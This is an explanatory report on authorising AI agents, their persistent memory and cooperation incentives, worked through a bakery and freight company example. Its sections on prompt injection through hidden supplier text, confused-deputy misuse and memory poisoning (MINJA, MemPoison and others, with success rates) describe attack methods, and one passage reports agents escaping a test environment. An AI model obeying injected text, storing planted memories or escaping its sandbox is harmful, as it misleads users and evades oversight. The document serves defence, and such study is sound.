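| | Authorisation server | Chain of signed credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Offline use | Agents need the server for each new token; services can check some tokens without it | Agents can delegate and services can check signatures without a server |
| Revocation | The server can refuse new tokens, but services that don't ask it may accept old ones until they expire | Services need up-to-date revocation information or short-lived credentials |
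| Privacy | The server can log each exchange | Each service may see earlier grants |
| Central dependence | Agents depend on the server, and services have to trust it | Services need to know whose key to trust at the start |

The simple chain above creates a privacy problem for the bakery. The freight agent carries the owner's original credential, so it can read her €2,000 limit and use it to set its price. South and colleagues point out that verifiable credentials can support selective disclosure, which lets the holder reveal only some of the claims. But if the €2,000 is hidden, the payment provider can't check that €300 is below it without a further cryptographic proof. With token exchange, the authorisation server makes the comparison and the freight agent sees only the €300, but the server's operator may learn about every company the bakery deals with.

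Neither approach has a clear advantage offline once revocation matters. A payment provider can check a chain's signatures without a connection, but it won't discover that the owner cancelled the order an hour ago. A service that checks a signed access token without contacting the issuer has the same problem. Revocation also gets harder when many customers share an agent, because cancelling the bakery's grant shouldn't shut out everyone else. The survey describes one system, VERA, that cancels a single link and keeps access to a shared agent open as long as another independent grant is valid.

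South and colleagues prefer a mixture of ordinary tokens and signed credentials, partly because OpenID software already has well-tested ways to renew tokens, revoke them and limit where they work. That seems right for most companies today. The bakery could use ordinary tokens with its payment provider, where it has an account, and signed credentials with a carrier it has never dealt with.

### The errors that MCP's 2026 rules prevent

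MCP uses authorisation servers but doesn't require every MCP server to have a login. The July revision applies established OAuth rules to clients that deal with many servers, where software can easily accept or send something meant for another server. Tabata (2026) stresses in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the revision adds no fundamentally new ideas.

**Issuer validation.** Suppose the freight company's software connects to both the customs service and a dishonest currency converter. An employee starts to log in to the converter, but the converter's authorisation server redirects the browser to the customs login page. The employee approves the request, and the customs server returns a one-time code, which the software would normally exchange for a token. Because the login started with the converter, the software sends the code to the converter's server. The converter's operator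 can then try to use it to get a customs token.

Under the new rule, the software records which authorisation server it expects before the login begins. It compares that record with the server's name in the reply and stops if they differ. Servers should include their names but don't yet have to. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lets the software continue if the name is missing and the expected server hasn't advertised that it sends one. In this attack, the expected server belongs to the attacker, who can leave out that advertisement. The protection therefore depends on the customs server including its name. A future revision is expected to make this compulsory.

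When the freight software registers with the customs authorisation server, it may receive an ID and a secret to identify itself. If it used the same secret at the converter's authorisation server, the converter's operator could pose as the freight software at customs. Model Context Protocol now requires clients to use such credentials only with the authorisation server that issued them.

**Client metadata documents.** A program can use a web address as its ID, and the authorisation server can fetch a metadata document there with the program's name, return addresses and other details. Under the older method, dynamic registration, a program signs up at each new server and supplies its own name, so a fraudulent program can register as "Example Freight" and the user may approve it. With a metadata document, an impostor can still copy the name but can't use an address on `freight.example` without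 controlling something on that domain. This helps only if the user or the server checks the domain. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) shows that these documents entered MCP before the July revision, which made them the preferred replacement for dynamic registration.

When a client requests a token, it must also state which MCP server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server. Without this check, the currency converter could use a token it had received to access the customs server.

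MCP also lets an agent ask for more authority during a job. If the freight agent has permission only to read a record and tries to file a declaration, the server can name the missing permission in its response. The client should then request a new token that covers the old permissions and the new one. If the owner approves, this is a new grant from the person entitled to give it, so it doesn't break the narrowing rule. But permissions can build up over a long job, so a token stolen near the end may be more useful to a thief than one stolen at the start.

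### When an agent has to stop and ask

A2A has a similar procedure for requests between agents. Suppose the freight agent needs the owner's permission to file a customs declaration in her name. It moves its task to `AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs. The purchasing agent can refuse, suggest something else or obtain the permission. If the purchasing agent is working on a task for an assistant on the owner's phone, it can move that task to `AUTH_REQUIRED` too. The request then travels up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide.

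By default, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the freight agent to receive the resulting credential outside the A2A conversation, preferably over a direct, secure channel. Ghumare explains that every agent in the chain can read a credential sent inside the messages. The assistant and the purchasing agent might use it themselves, log it or reveal it after a prompt injection. If companies agree to send credentials through the chain anyway, the specification recommends encrypting them for the freight agent and making them work only for that agent.

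A2A doesn't define what the owner has approved. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes a working draft that leaves the credential's scope, lifetime and revocation to the companies or to an extension. Under the draft, an agent can't treat the `AUTH_REQUIRED` state as permission. It also can't assume that an approval covers later messages about the same task, so permission to file one declaration doesn't automatically cover a corrected one.

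AGNTCY suggests a short-lived credential that names the task, the action and the resource, but its own identity service doesn't issue one yet. The credential would also be difficult to enforce, because an A2A message has no standard field for the operation it requests. An MCP gateway can read the operation's name, such as `file_declaration`, from a header, but an A2A gateway may receive only a paragraph of prose. The sender could label the operation through an extension, but the receiver would have to use that label only to restrict what the agent may do, because otherwise an agent could gain authority just by claiming it.

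An experimental extension from A2A lets an agent request verifiable credentials during a task. The freight agent could use it to ask for proof that the bakery is a registered importer. That would confirm the bakery's registration, but the companies would still have to agree on what the proof permits.

An approval also has to come from the owner herself. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues say that an agent must not treat a click in its own interface as sufficient authorisation, because the authorisation server makes the final decision. The server could instead send a notification to her phone and issue a token after she accepts. They acknowledge that the existing standard for such notifications doesn't fit approvals mid-job very well.

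### The confused deputy

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone else induces it to use its legitimate authority for their own purposes. Suppose a rival bakery, also a customer of the freight company, asks the freight agent for a quote and tells it to include the first bakery's latest customs record "for comparison". The agent uses its valid token for that record to read it, then sends the record to the rival.

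The customs service has no reason to refuse the query. The token hasn't expired, has a valid signature from the right issuer, names the right owner, agent and record, and permits reading. But it doesn't show which customer's request led to the query or who will receive the answer. Among its security risks, the Model Context Protocol lists a version of this problem in which an attacker exploits an MCP server that passes requests on to other services.

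The freight company can prevent this case by having ordinary code choose the token. The code would make the first bakery's token available only while the agent works on that bakery's tasks, so a request from the rival would fail. A single company account with access to every customer's records would not provide this protection.

Separate tokens don't help if the hostile instruction arrives in the same task whose token it needs. The vanilla supplier could send the first bakery a packing list with hidden text that tells the agent to email the customs record to an "insurance office". The freight agent would then use the first bakery's token and get the right record, but email it to the wrong recipient. Customs can't detect this, because the agent sends the email after the query has finished. As with the diverted invoice, the freight company would have to check the recipient.

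Narrow permissions still limit the damage. The attacker gets one record and can't use the same token to file a declaration or collect the deposit. South and colleagues recommend such limits on resources because the limits remain in force even when someone has tricked the model.

AGNTCY makes a broader claim, but its example is less convincing. In an OpenAI evaluation, agents escaped a test environment and reached systems at the AI company Hugging Face. AGNTCY blames this on giving authority to an agent as a whole rather than for a particular task. But the agents escaped through an unknown software flaw. Narrower permissions might have restricted what the agents could do afterwards, but wouldn't have fixed the flaw.

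### Signed instructions for payment

The bakery could give the purchasing agent a card number and tell it to spend no more than €300 on the deposit. South and colleagues advise against this because it depends on the model behaving reliably and resisting attacks. They would have a service store the card and enforce the limit.

A payment provider can enforce limits set in a signed payment instruction. For example, the owner's phone could sign a statement that Example Freight Ltd may receive up to €300 before 14 December. The provider would check the signature, recipient, amount and date before releasing any money. If a prompt injection caused the agent to replace the freight company's bank account with an attacker's, the provider would reject the payment, provided the signed instruction identifies the correct account.

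Several companies are developing formats for this kind of evidence:

| Proposal | Main developer | Purpose | Status at the FIDO Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | Delegate and authorise purchases by agents | Google is transferring ownership |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google | Keep a shared record of what the user approved | Mastercard has contributed it |
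| x401 | Proof | Show who stands behind an agent and what they authorised | Proof has announced that it will submit it |

The FIDO Alliance is an industry group known for passkeys, which let people log in without passwords. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* describes two FIDO working groups that will use AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points. The groups plan to cover how users instruct agents, how agents prove whom they act for, and how purchases stay within the user's limits. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the authentication group, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. Contributing the two proposals to this work doesn't make either one a FIDO standard.

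x401 lets a website or service ask an agent for specific proof. For example, the freight company might require evidence that a verified person with authority to sign for the bakery approved this order. The agent presents a credential and an authorisation, and the freight company checks the issuer, the claim and the action. As with carrier licences, each service chooses which issuers to accept.

Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* reports Proof's own announcement that it plans to submit x401 to FIDO. Proof sells digital identities that can be used to answer x401 requests, so it would benefit if many services adopted the protocol. Other issuers can provide compatible credentials, which should reduce the risk of depending on one company.

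### A signed limit and what the owner meant

Suppose the owner signs an instruction to buy vanilla from Madagascar for at most €2,000, with delivery by 14 December. She has in mind about 8 kg of good pods at the usual price. The purchasing agent finds a supplier whose website contains hidden text praising its "exclusive" vanilla, and pays €1,990 for 3 kg. The product, origin, price and date all satisfy the instruction, so the payment provider approves the purchase.

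The owner could also specify the weight, the grade and a maximum price per kilo. Each condition would rule out some bad purchases but might also rule out a good one, such as 7.5 kg at half the usual price. She would have to think of these conditions in advance, which is part of the work she hoped to hand to the agent.

South and colleagues suggest that a model translate plain-language instructions into formal rules for the user to review. In their example, a user lets an agent work in a project's directories but excludes financial folders. The model writes a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023". If the project also has invoices in a folder called "admin", the agent may still have access to them unless the user notices the omission. They leave testing the reliability of such translations to future work.

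Other designs don't solve this problem either. Kasselman and colleagues leave how to translate an agent's mission into permissions outside the scope of their draft. AGNTCY would show the original goal to the person approving an action, but says that services further down the chain can't check a request against a goal written in free-form prose.

The owner would have a better chance of noticing the mistake if she had to approve the order just before payment, because "3 kg for €1,990" is easier to judge than an abstract budget. But if she were asked about every small purchase, she would be like the clerk with a hundred calls to approve, a problem South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. The bakery could let the €300 deposit go through automatically and ask her only about larger or unusual payments. She would then have time to read the €1,990 order properly, although she would still have to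 take the supplier's word for the quality of the vanilla.

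## How memory is stored, shared and moved between agents

After one order, the bakery's owner knows what arrived and when, which is better evidence than the supplier's word. Her purchasing agent can use that experience for the next order only if some software has kept a record of it, because a language model doesn't learn from the jobs it does. It starts each session with only the text that the host puts in its context. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores outside the model and retrieves in later sessions.

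### From a late delivery to a stored memory

Suppose the vanilla arrives on 13 December, two days after the date in the freight company's quote. The record of that delay goes through a cycle:

1. The memory software selects what to keep, here the delay and not the forty routine messages about the shipment.
2. It writes a short entry, usually with a date and a source.
3. It indexes the entry. A common method is to compute an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
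4. When the owner orders vanilla again, the software retrieves the entries that best fit the request.
5. The host places those entries in the model's context, next to the owner's instructions.
6. The software revises the entry if it gets better information, for instance that a port strike caused the delay.
7. It deletes the entry when the owner asks or when a time limit runs out.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) describes two ways to handle the first two steps. In assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model writes memories itself by calling a memory tool. In other systems, such as the open-source framework Mem0, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and chooses what to store. That program may store something after the model has finished its answer and the user has moved on.

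Entries also differ in kind. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, an IBM report, sort them into three types that need different treatment:

| Type | Example from the purchasing agent | Treatment over time |
|---|---|---|
| Event (episodic) | The vanilla arrived on 13 December, two days late | Stays as it happened, though software may shorten it |
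| Fact (semantic) | The owner doesn't want vanilla powder | Gives way to a new fact when it changes |
| Procedure (procedural) | Ask for the certificate of origin before booking a ship | Merges with similar lessons |

Mixing memory types in one index can make short facts hard to find. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a programmer who once told an agent always to use Java 11. After a week of long records from tool calls, searches return those records instead of the one-line preference, which is still in the store.

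### How a score picks one entry

The purchasing agent may have thousands of entries but room in its context for only a few. Suppose its software searches for "Example Freight late delivery vanilla" and finds two candidates. Entry A reads "The vanilla from Example Freight came two days after the quoted date." Entry B reads "Example Freight: late delivery of cake boxes, one day. Late delivery fee refunded."

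The software ranks all entries twice, once by similarity of embeddings and once by matching words. It can then combine the two lists with reciprocal rank fusion, an older formula that Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, uses for agent memory:

```text
score = 1 / (60 + position by meaning) + 1 / (60 + position by words)
```

Positions start at 0. Entry B ranks first by word matching because it repeats the words "late delivery", but fourth by meaning because it is about cake boxes.

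| Entry | Position by meaning | Position by words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, late vanilla | 0 | 1 | 1/60 + 1/61 = 0.0331 |
| B, late cake boxes | 3 | 0 | 1/63 + 1/60 = 0.0325 |

If there is room for only one entry, the model reads the one about the vanilla. The scores are close, and a slightly different search could reverse the order. The score measures only how well an entry matches the search, so a false entry with the right wording would score just as high. The attacks described below rely on this.

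### Three meanings of shared memory

**Moving a user's memory between products.** If the owner switches to a new assistant, she may want it to know her suppliers and her dislike of vanilla powder. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports that production systems can already import and export memory and rebuild its index. Coding agents have a simpler way to carry instructions between products, using plain text files, for which AGENTS.md is an open format. According to Jayaram and colleagues, developers who use Claude Code, Codex and other agents on the same project still find their preferences scattered across each tool's own memory and instruction files.

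**Several agents using one store.** The bakery's purchasing and bookkeeping agents could both read and write the record of late deliveries. Jayaram and colleagues cite managed memory services from Amazon and Cloudflare, but add that such services are usually tied to one host or cloud, so sharing a store with the freight company's agent would be much harder than sharing it within the bakery. Dey and Viradecha (2026) claim in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* that no major agent cloud platform offers hosted memory with a separate login for each agent, which seems too strong given the Amazon and Cloudflare services.

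**Exchanging learned procedures.** The freight agent might learn that customs rejects declarations that omit the plant's Latin name, and pass on that lesson without the customer records it came from. *Co-TAP* (2025), from the telecoms company ZTE, proposes a protocol in which agents store raw memories, extract the valuable parts and distil them into knowledge that other agents can use. The existing system AgentKB pools lessons from several kinds of task, but *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a study of coding agents, argues that its developers did not analyse which forms of knowledge transfer well.

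### memorywire's five operations

Memory frameworks store their records in different ways. Mem0 files them by user and Letta by agent, while Cognee builds a graph of linked facts. A company that changes framework has to write its own migration program, and may lose any field that the new framework lacks. Munirathinam, an independent researcher, proposes memorywire as a common format with five operations:

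| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `remember` | Writes an entry |
| `recall` | Searches for entries |
| `forget` | Deletes entries |
| `merge` | Combines duplicates |
| `expire` | Removes or downgrades entries by age, confidence or lack of use |

A `remember` request for the late delivery could look like this:

```json
{
  "agent_id": "bakery-purchasing",
  "type": "episodic",
  "content": "Vanilla from Example Freight arrived two days late.",
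  "source": "delivery-note",
  "confidence": 0.9,
  "expires_at": 1828656000000,
  "approval_required": true
}
```

The `type` can also be semantic, procedural or emotional. An emotional entry might record a user's anxiety about flying. The last field keeps the entry out of searches until a person approves it.

MCP could expose these operations as ordinary tools, and Munirathinam estimates that wrapping a memory system this way takes fifteen minutes. He argues that doing so loses information, because MCP would present five unrelated tools, treat the memory type as just another text argument, and leave the approval process outside the protocol.

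The argument is stronger for some of these losses than for others. An MCP tool's input schema can list the four permitted types, so the type need not be lost. But MCP doesn't guarantee that `forget` means the same thing on every server. One might delete the entry and another only hide it. A shared memory format could define a common meaning and still be sent over MCP. Munirathinam describes a wrapper that does this and hopes eventually to offer memorywire as an MCP extension.

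He has built working software with adapters for five storage systems. In a test with 100 facts that he wrote himself, the software returned the answer among the first five results for all 42 queries that had one. It also returned irrelevant entries for all eight queries that had no answer in the store, because it has no minimum score. A purchasing agent that asked about a carrier it had never used would therefore get another carrier's delivery record, and the model would have to detect the mismatch.

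The adapters passed 68 of 80 compatibility checks and skipped the other 12 because of known limitations. Cognee's public interface, for example, doesn't give callers the ID they need to delete a single record. A preliminary run scored 0.417 on 12 questions from one established memory benchmark and 0.150 on 10 questions from another, too few to support any conclusion about quality. Munirathinam blames the small embedding model for the weak results on harder questions. The format is still a draft and may change in incompatible ways.

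### The case for memory as middleware

Jayaram and colleagues at IBM want a layer of software between agents and memory stores, so that a company can replace either without rewriting the other. They argue that agent memory needs a common interface like SQL, the query language that relational databases share, which lets programs switch between them.

Two SQL databases with the same data should give the same answer to a simple query, but two memory stores with the same entries can rank them differently. A standard interface would let developers connect a new store, but the agent might not behave as it did before.

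The team's software, altk-evolve, records an agent's runs, breaks them into subtasks and generalises the lessons. For example, it might turn "Add this song to Anna's playlist" into advice about adding songs to any playlist. The software then merges similar lessons and returns the relevant ones before a new task. The agent can use some of these functions as MCP tools, with filters for memory types, while people inspect and consolidate memories through separate interfaces. This suggests that the losses Munirathinam describes are manageable when one team designs both the tools and the store.

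The test used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several apps, and the same GPT-4.1 agent with and without memory:

| | Without memory | With altk-evolve |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks completed | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| Scenarios with every task completed | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Hard scenarios with every task completed | 19.1% | 47.6% |

Medium scenarios stayed at 56.2%. These results show that stored lessons can help one agent considerably. The software also runs with four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, but the preliminary report has no figures on how well a lesson from one works in another.

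### Permissioned spaces and user-owned memory

Agentverse is Fetch.ai's cloud platform for agents. Dey and Viradecha, who don't work for Fetch.ai, propose adding shared memory spaces to it. An agent would need the right verifiable credential to enter a space. For example, a bakery could open a space for a single shipment, admit a freight agent and close it afterwards. Each space would have its own address, and agents would reach it through MCP.

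Agentverse does not offer any of this yet. In the first quarter of 2026, Dey and Viradecha examined the platform's 204 documented interface addresses and found only a simple key-value store, which returns whatever an agent saved under a given label. Agents cannot search it by content or use it to share information with each other. Dey and Viradecha's proposal is a design for 2030, and they leave open how much privacy an agent could expect for information it puts in a shared space. A credential would control who enters, but an agent that had read the bakery's budget could copy it before the space closed.

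*Memory as Asset* (Pan, Huang and Yang, 2026) proposes giving users control over memory. Each memory would include its content, context, owner, permissions and version. People could share selected memories in groups, or license and sell them over an exchange network. A provider could still host the data if encryption kept it accessible only to the owner.

The paper is an early draft that proposes an architecture but reports no measurements. Its principles give individual people ownership of memories, but the storage system it describes contradicts this by assigning each memory to the agent that generated or acquired it. Under the second rule, a freight agent that bought a record of the bakery's orders would own its copy. The design also assumes a filter that admits only beneficial knowledge, but the paper doesn't explain how software could recognise such knowledge.

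### The same text in a different model

Copying entries is the easier part of moving memory between products. If the new product uses a different embedding model, the old embeddings won't work with its searches, so it has to index every entry again. Its language model may also respond differently to the same text. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) argues that a stored text can help one model and confuse another. For example, "Use the usual carrier unless timing is tight" might be enough for a model that checks the calendar on its own, while another needs to be told that "tight" means under ten days.

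*MemCollab* (2026) compared agents that used memory from their own runs with agents that used memory from another model's runs. Agents using another model's memory could perform worse. The paper addresses this by contrasting runs from different models to derive lessons that don't depend on any one model's tendencies.

Memory doesn't always transfer badly, though. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* describes an experiment by Xia and colleagues in which GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro built a graph of memories for two small Qwen models. Across seven sets of questions, the choice of builder made little difference overall. Which model reads a memory probably matters less for a stored answer to a factual question than for a piece of advice.

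One alternative is to keep the full history and let each new model build its own memory from it. *MIGRO* (2026) compares systems that do this with systems that transfer a finished memory, including a transfer from a Qwen model to a Mistral model and then to a larger Gemma model. Rebuilding lets the new model organise the material in its own way, but it requires storing every old conversation, which is expensive and bad for privacy.

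Before an upgrade, the bakery's software company could replay some old orders with the new model and the old memory. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* recommends comparing memory designs under the same model change and the same repair budget, because good results on the first day don't show that a memory store will still work after the next upgrade.

### How an attacker plants a memory

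Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile entries in an agent's persistent memory to affect its later behaviour. For example, hidden text in a supplier's price list could make a purchasing agent store "The owner wants freight deposits sent to account 4471." An ordinary prompt injection has to work while the agent is reading the price list, but a planted memory can go unused for months and then affect every later deposit. By then, the price list is no longer in the context, and the entry looks like something the owner once said.

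An early attack, AgentPoison (2024), required direct access to the agent's memory store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, which needs only an ordinary user's access. The attacker asks normal-looking questions with false reasoning added, for example that one patient's records have moved to another patient's number. The agent repeats the reasoning in its answer and stores it. Over several questions, the attacker shortens the added text until the stored entries look legitimate. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these entries and may look up the wrong person.

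*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) quotes the original results for the MINJA attack as over 95% for injection and over 70% for attack success on most datasets. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a hospital records agent with one memory shared by all staff, once with the memory empty and once with it already containing six legitimate entries.

| Model | Store at the start | Injection success | Attack success |
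|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Six honest entries | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Six honest entries | 99.95% | 0% |

The honest entries helped partly because only three memories fitted into the context, and the software chose the ones that needed the fewest letter changes to match the doctor's question. The poisoned entries mentioned a second patient number, so they matched the question less closely than honest entries about the first patient. With Llama, nearly all the injections still succeeded, but Sunil and colleagues think the model followed the correct examples instead of the poisoned ones.

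This result is a useful correction to experiments with empty memory stores, but it offers little reassurance because the test involved only one pair of patients and two small models that are now old. An attacker who expects the false entry to compete with other entries can also word it to resemble future questions.

### Attacks that wait for a later session

In the attack by Pulipaka and colleagues, the attacker can't see the memory store or talk to the agent, and controls only a document that the user asks the agent to read. The researchers first used a model to search for a reusable text that makes assistants save whatever memory the attacker wants. They could then rewrite the false memory to bring its embedding closer to those of likely future requests. An attack succeeds only if the system stores the entry, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it.

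The storage test used 700 pairs of documents and false memories, with documents that included news articles, legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 in the 200 cases that targeted an agent's actions. The choice of model also mattered greatly for poisoned tool descriptions.

For the later stages, the researchers used 400 of the false memories in new sessions without the original document. The abstract and the introduction both give a range of 60–89%, but the abstract applies it to harmful actions after retrieval and the introduction to retrieval itself. The figures for the whole attack are clearer. When a separate program managed the memory, the attack succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of the conversation tests and in up to 66% of tests where the agent's new task was close to the attacker's goal.

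Choosing carefully what to store isn't a reliable defence either. *MemPoison* (May 2026), one of two papers from that year with the same name, describes an attack on systems that extract only selected information from a conversation. It reports success rates of up to 0.95 with no loss of accuracy on benign tasks.

The other, *MemPoison* (July 2026), is a benchmark of ten agents. Without poisoned memory, they completed 91–97% of their tasks correctly. With poisoned memory and no defence, their answers shifted towards the attacker's target in 55–67% of cases. Poisoned entries from other agents or tool results did more damage than those from users, which is a bad sign for shared stores. If the bakery's bookkeeping agent trusts whatever the purchasing agent has written, a supplier who fools the purchasing agent can also influence the bookkeeping agent.

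Developers can reduce the risk of memory poisoning by having agents store and retrieve less, but this makes long tasks harder for the agents. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that eager writing and retrieval give attackers more openings, and that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

### Defences for a memory store

**Source labels.** If every entry records where its content came from, the bakery can remove everything that came from a dishonest supplier. Munirathinam tested this with PurgeBench, his own benchmark, which plants 30 hostile entries in a store and scores the clean-up:

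```text
recovery = harmonic mean(share of poison removed, share of useful memory kept)
           × resistance to the poison's return
```

Removing memory entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven methods, on a measure where deleting nothing and deleting everything both score zero. A scanner that searched for typical attack phrases and leaked secrets scored 0.036. Such a search doesn't detect a false account number, which looks like a real one.

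No automatic method could remove a hostile instruction from an otherwise true entry from a trusted source while keeping the rest of the store. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. The label also has to name the right source. If the purchasing agent reads a supplier's price list and the software records the agent as the source of the resulting memory, the supplier's text will be trusted as if it came from the agent.

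**Signed entries.** A signature shows who wrote an entry, not whether the entry is true. The freight company can sign a statement that the vanilla arrived on time even if it arrived late, and the purchasing agent, misled by the price list, can sign the false account number. Once the bakery discovered the error, it would at least know whose entries to examine.

Giving each customer a separate store prevents one customer from planting entries for another, as the MINJA attack did in the shared hospital memory. It also prevents agents from learning useful lessons from one another. Separation doesn't help when a hostile document reaches the agent that owns the store.

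A company can also keep several copies of a memory store and compare their search results. Munirathinam simulated three stores, one of them hostile. With reciprocal rank fusion, which scores entries by their rank in each store's results, a true entry at the top of both honest lists scored about 0.033 and a false one at the top of the hostile list only 0.017, so all the right answers stayed in the top five results. When the software ranked entries by their highest score from any store, it found only half the right answers, and 80% of the results came from the attacker.

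The simulation assumed that the two honest stores always ranked the right entries first, and it tested a hostile store rather than a hostile entry. By default, memorywire writes each new memory to every store, so if the purchasing agent saves the false account number, all three will contain it.

**Review.** With approval switched on, memorywire shows a person each proposed entry and what it would change. The owner might well reject an entry that gives a new account number for freight deposits. Approval is off by default. Nobody can read every entry a busy agent writes, so approval makes most sense for memories about payments, passwords and permissions. An optional setting approves entries automatically after a reviewer has made the same decision often enough. A patient attacker could probably exploit this by first sending harmless entries of the same kind. Munirathinam has planned a study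 with real reviewers but has not yet run it.

**Expiry.** Sunil and colleagues lower the trust score of old entries over time and leave out those that fall below a threshold. They found the threshold hard to set, because a strict one can reject every entry and a loose one lets subtle attacks through. Age is also a poor sign that an entry is poisoned. The false account number may do damage the morning after it is stored, while the owner's old note about a nut allergy remains important. Rules that delete only unused entries will miss a planted memory that the agent retrieves every week.

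For payments, the owner's signed instruction is a better safeguard than any of these, because it works regardless of what the agent remembers. No comparable safeguard protects against a false memory that a rival carrier is always late.

### Information that turns up in the wrong place

An accurate memory can also do harm if the agent uses it in the wrong setting. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. When the assistant later helps with an application for disability accommodations, it brings up the earlier search to recommend insurance, though the user never chose to connect the two.

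New America argues that such reuse strains three principles of privacy law. Consent means little if one request sets off dozens of exchanges that the user doesn't see. Limiting data to a stated purpose is difficult when an agent combines it in new ways for each task. Collecting as little data as possible conflicts with an agent's need for background information. The brief overstates MCP's role by largely blaming it for these problems and describing it as making memory persistent and shared between services. MCP carries calls to tools and has no memory function. A product's designers decide what memory to keep and which tasks may use it.

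They can therefore limit the problem by keeping separate memories for separate purposes. Jayaram and colleagues propose restricting each search to one user, project or task by default, and keeping memories private until someone publishes them. In the vanilla deal, the freight agent could keep the bakery's delivery address for the next booking but exclude the bakery's €2,000 budget from any search it makes while setting a price. The bakery would have to trust the freight company to do this, since it can't see the freight agent's memory.

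### What remains after deletion

Suppose the owner asks the freight company to delete that budget. The company may have it in several forms:

- the original message;
- a one-line summary in the search index;
- copies in other stores and backups;
- a general lesson that the agent drew from many customers, such as "small bakeries rarely negotiate".

Deleting the summary does not delete the original. In altk-evolve, each summary points to the full text, which helps software find and delete both. The lesson is harder to delete because it combines the bakery's data with everyone else's and no longer mentions the bakery. The freight agent could still use the lesson to charge the owner more. Jayaram and colleagues list tracing a memory's origins through such mergers as an open problem.

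"Delete" can mean either hiding an entry or erasing it. By default, memorywire's `forget` only hides an entry, so that people can undo mistakes and audit the change. A separate option erases it, for requests under privacy law, though Cognee's missing record IDs hinder this. Once the freight agent has sent the budget to a third company, erasing the freight company's copy doesn't erase the third company's.

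Pan and colleagues propose permissions that travel with a memory. Honest recipients could use these to check what they may do with the memory, but a dishonest recipient could ignore them. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because an agent has to decrypt a memory before its model can use it.

Memory that can't move has risks too, because it gives its provider power over the user. After two years, an assistant that knows all of a business owner's suppliers and preferences is hard to leave, even if the provider raises its prices or weakens its privacy rules. Pan and colleagues object to centralised memory services for this reason. Portability would let the owner take her records with her if she left, and a plain-language export would let her see what the assistant had stored, which New America says users often can't do.

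The move may not improve her privacy. If the first provider keeps its copy, two companies will have her data instead of one. An import can also carry a planted memory into the new assistant, possibly without the label showing it came from a supplier's price list. The owner would do well to read the file before importing it, remove what the new assistant doesn't need, and ask the old provider to erase its copy only after checking that the new copy works.

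## How persistent identity and memory affect cooperation

The purchasing agent's record of the late vanilla delivery helps the bakery choose a carrier for its next order. It can also affect how the freight company behaves now, because a company that expects its customers to remember has a reason to deliver on time. This only works if the bakery recognises the company when it comes back. Game theory gives fairly precise conditions under which recognition and memory are enough to keep two parties cooperating.

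### Why it matters to recognise a partner

Suppose the bakery and the freight company do business every month. Each can cooperate (ship carefully, pay in full) or cheat. Their monthly profits, in arbitrary units, are:

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **You cheat** | 3 | 0 |

If they meet only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 0, although they could have had 2 each, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma.

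Now let them meet every month, and let δ be the weight that a company gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. δ is close to 1 for a patient company that expects the business to continue, and lower if either side may soon leave. Suppose also that one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger. Then:

```text
always cooperate:     2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ...  =  2 / (1 − δ)
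cheat now:            3 + 0 + 0 + ...     =  3
cooperation holds if  2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3,  so  δ ≥ 1/3
```

At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 20 and cheating 3. At δ = 0.25, cooperation is worth only 2.67, so the company cheats.

The condition shows only that cooperation can last once it starts, because if two companies always cheat each other, neither has a reason to change on its own. The grim trigger also works badly when there are mistakes. If 1% of honest deliveries look like cheating, for example because of a port strike, the relationship has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 deliveries. A more forgiving bakery could stop buying for one month and then start again, but this punishes cheating less, so cooperation then needs a δ of at least 1/2.

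### Coming back under a new name

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. The freight company could cheat the bakery in May, close its account and come back in June as "Swift Spice Logistics", with a new key and no history. If the bakery trusts newcomers, the company loses only the cost of the new identity, *F*:

```text
extra profit from cheating now:  3 − 2 = 1
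cost of a new identity next month, at today's value:  δF
cooperation holds if  δF ≥ 1
```

At δ = 0.9, *F* must be at least 1.11. Patience no longer helps much, because even at δ = 1 the new identity has to cost at least 1. Some DIDs cost nothing to create, and the one that Xu and colleagues registered on Ethereum cost less than a dollar. Neither price would deter a company that can gain hundreds of euros by cheating.

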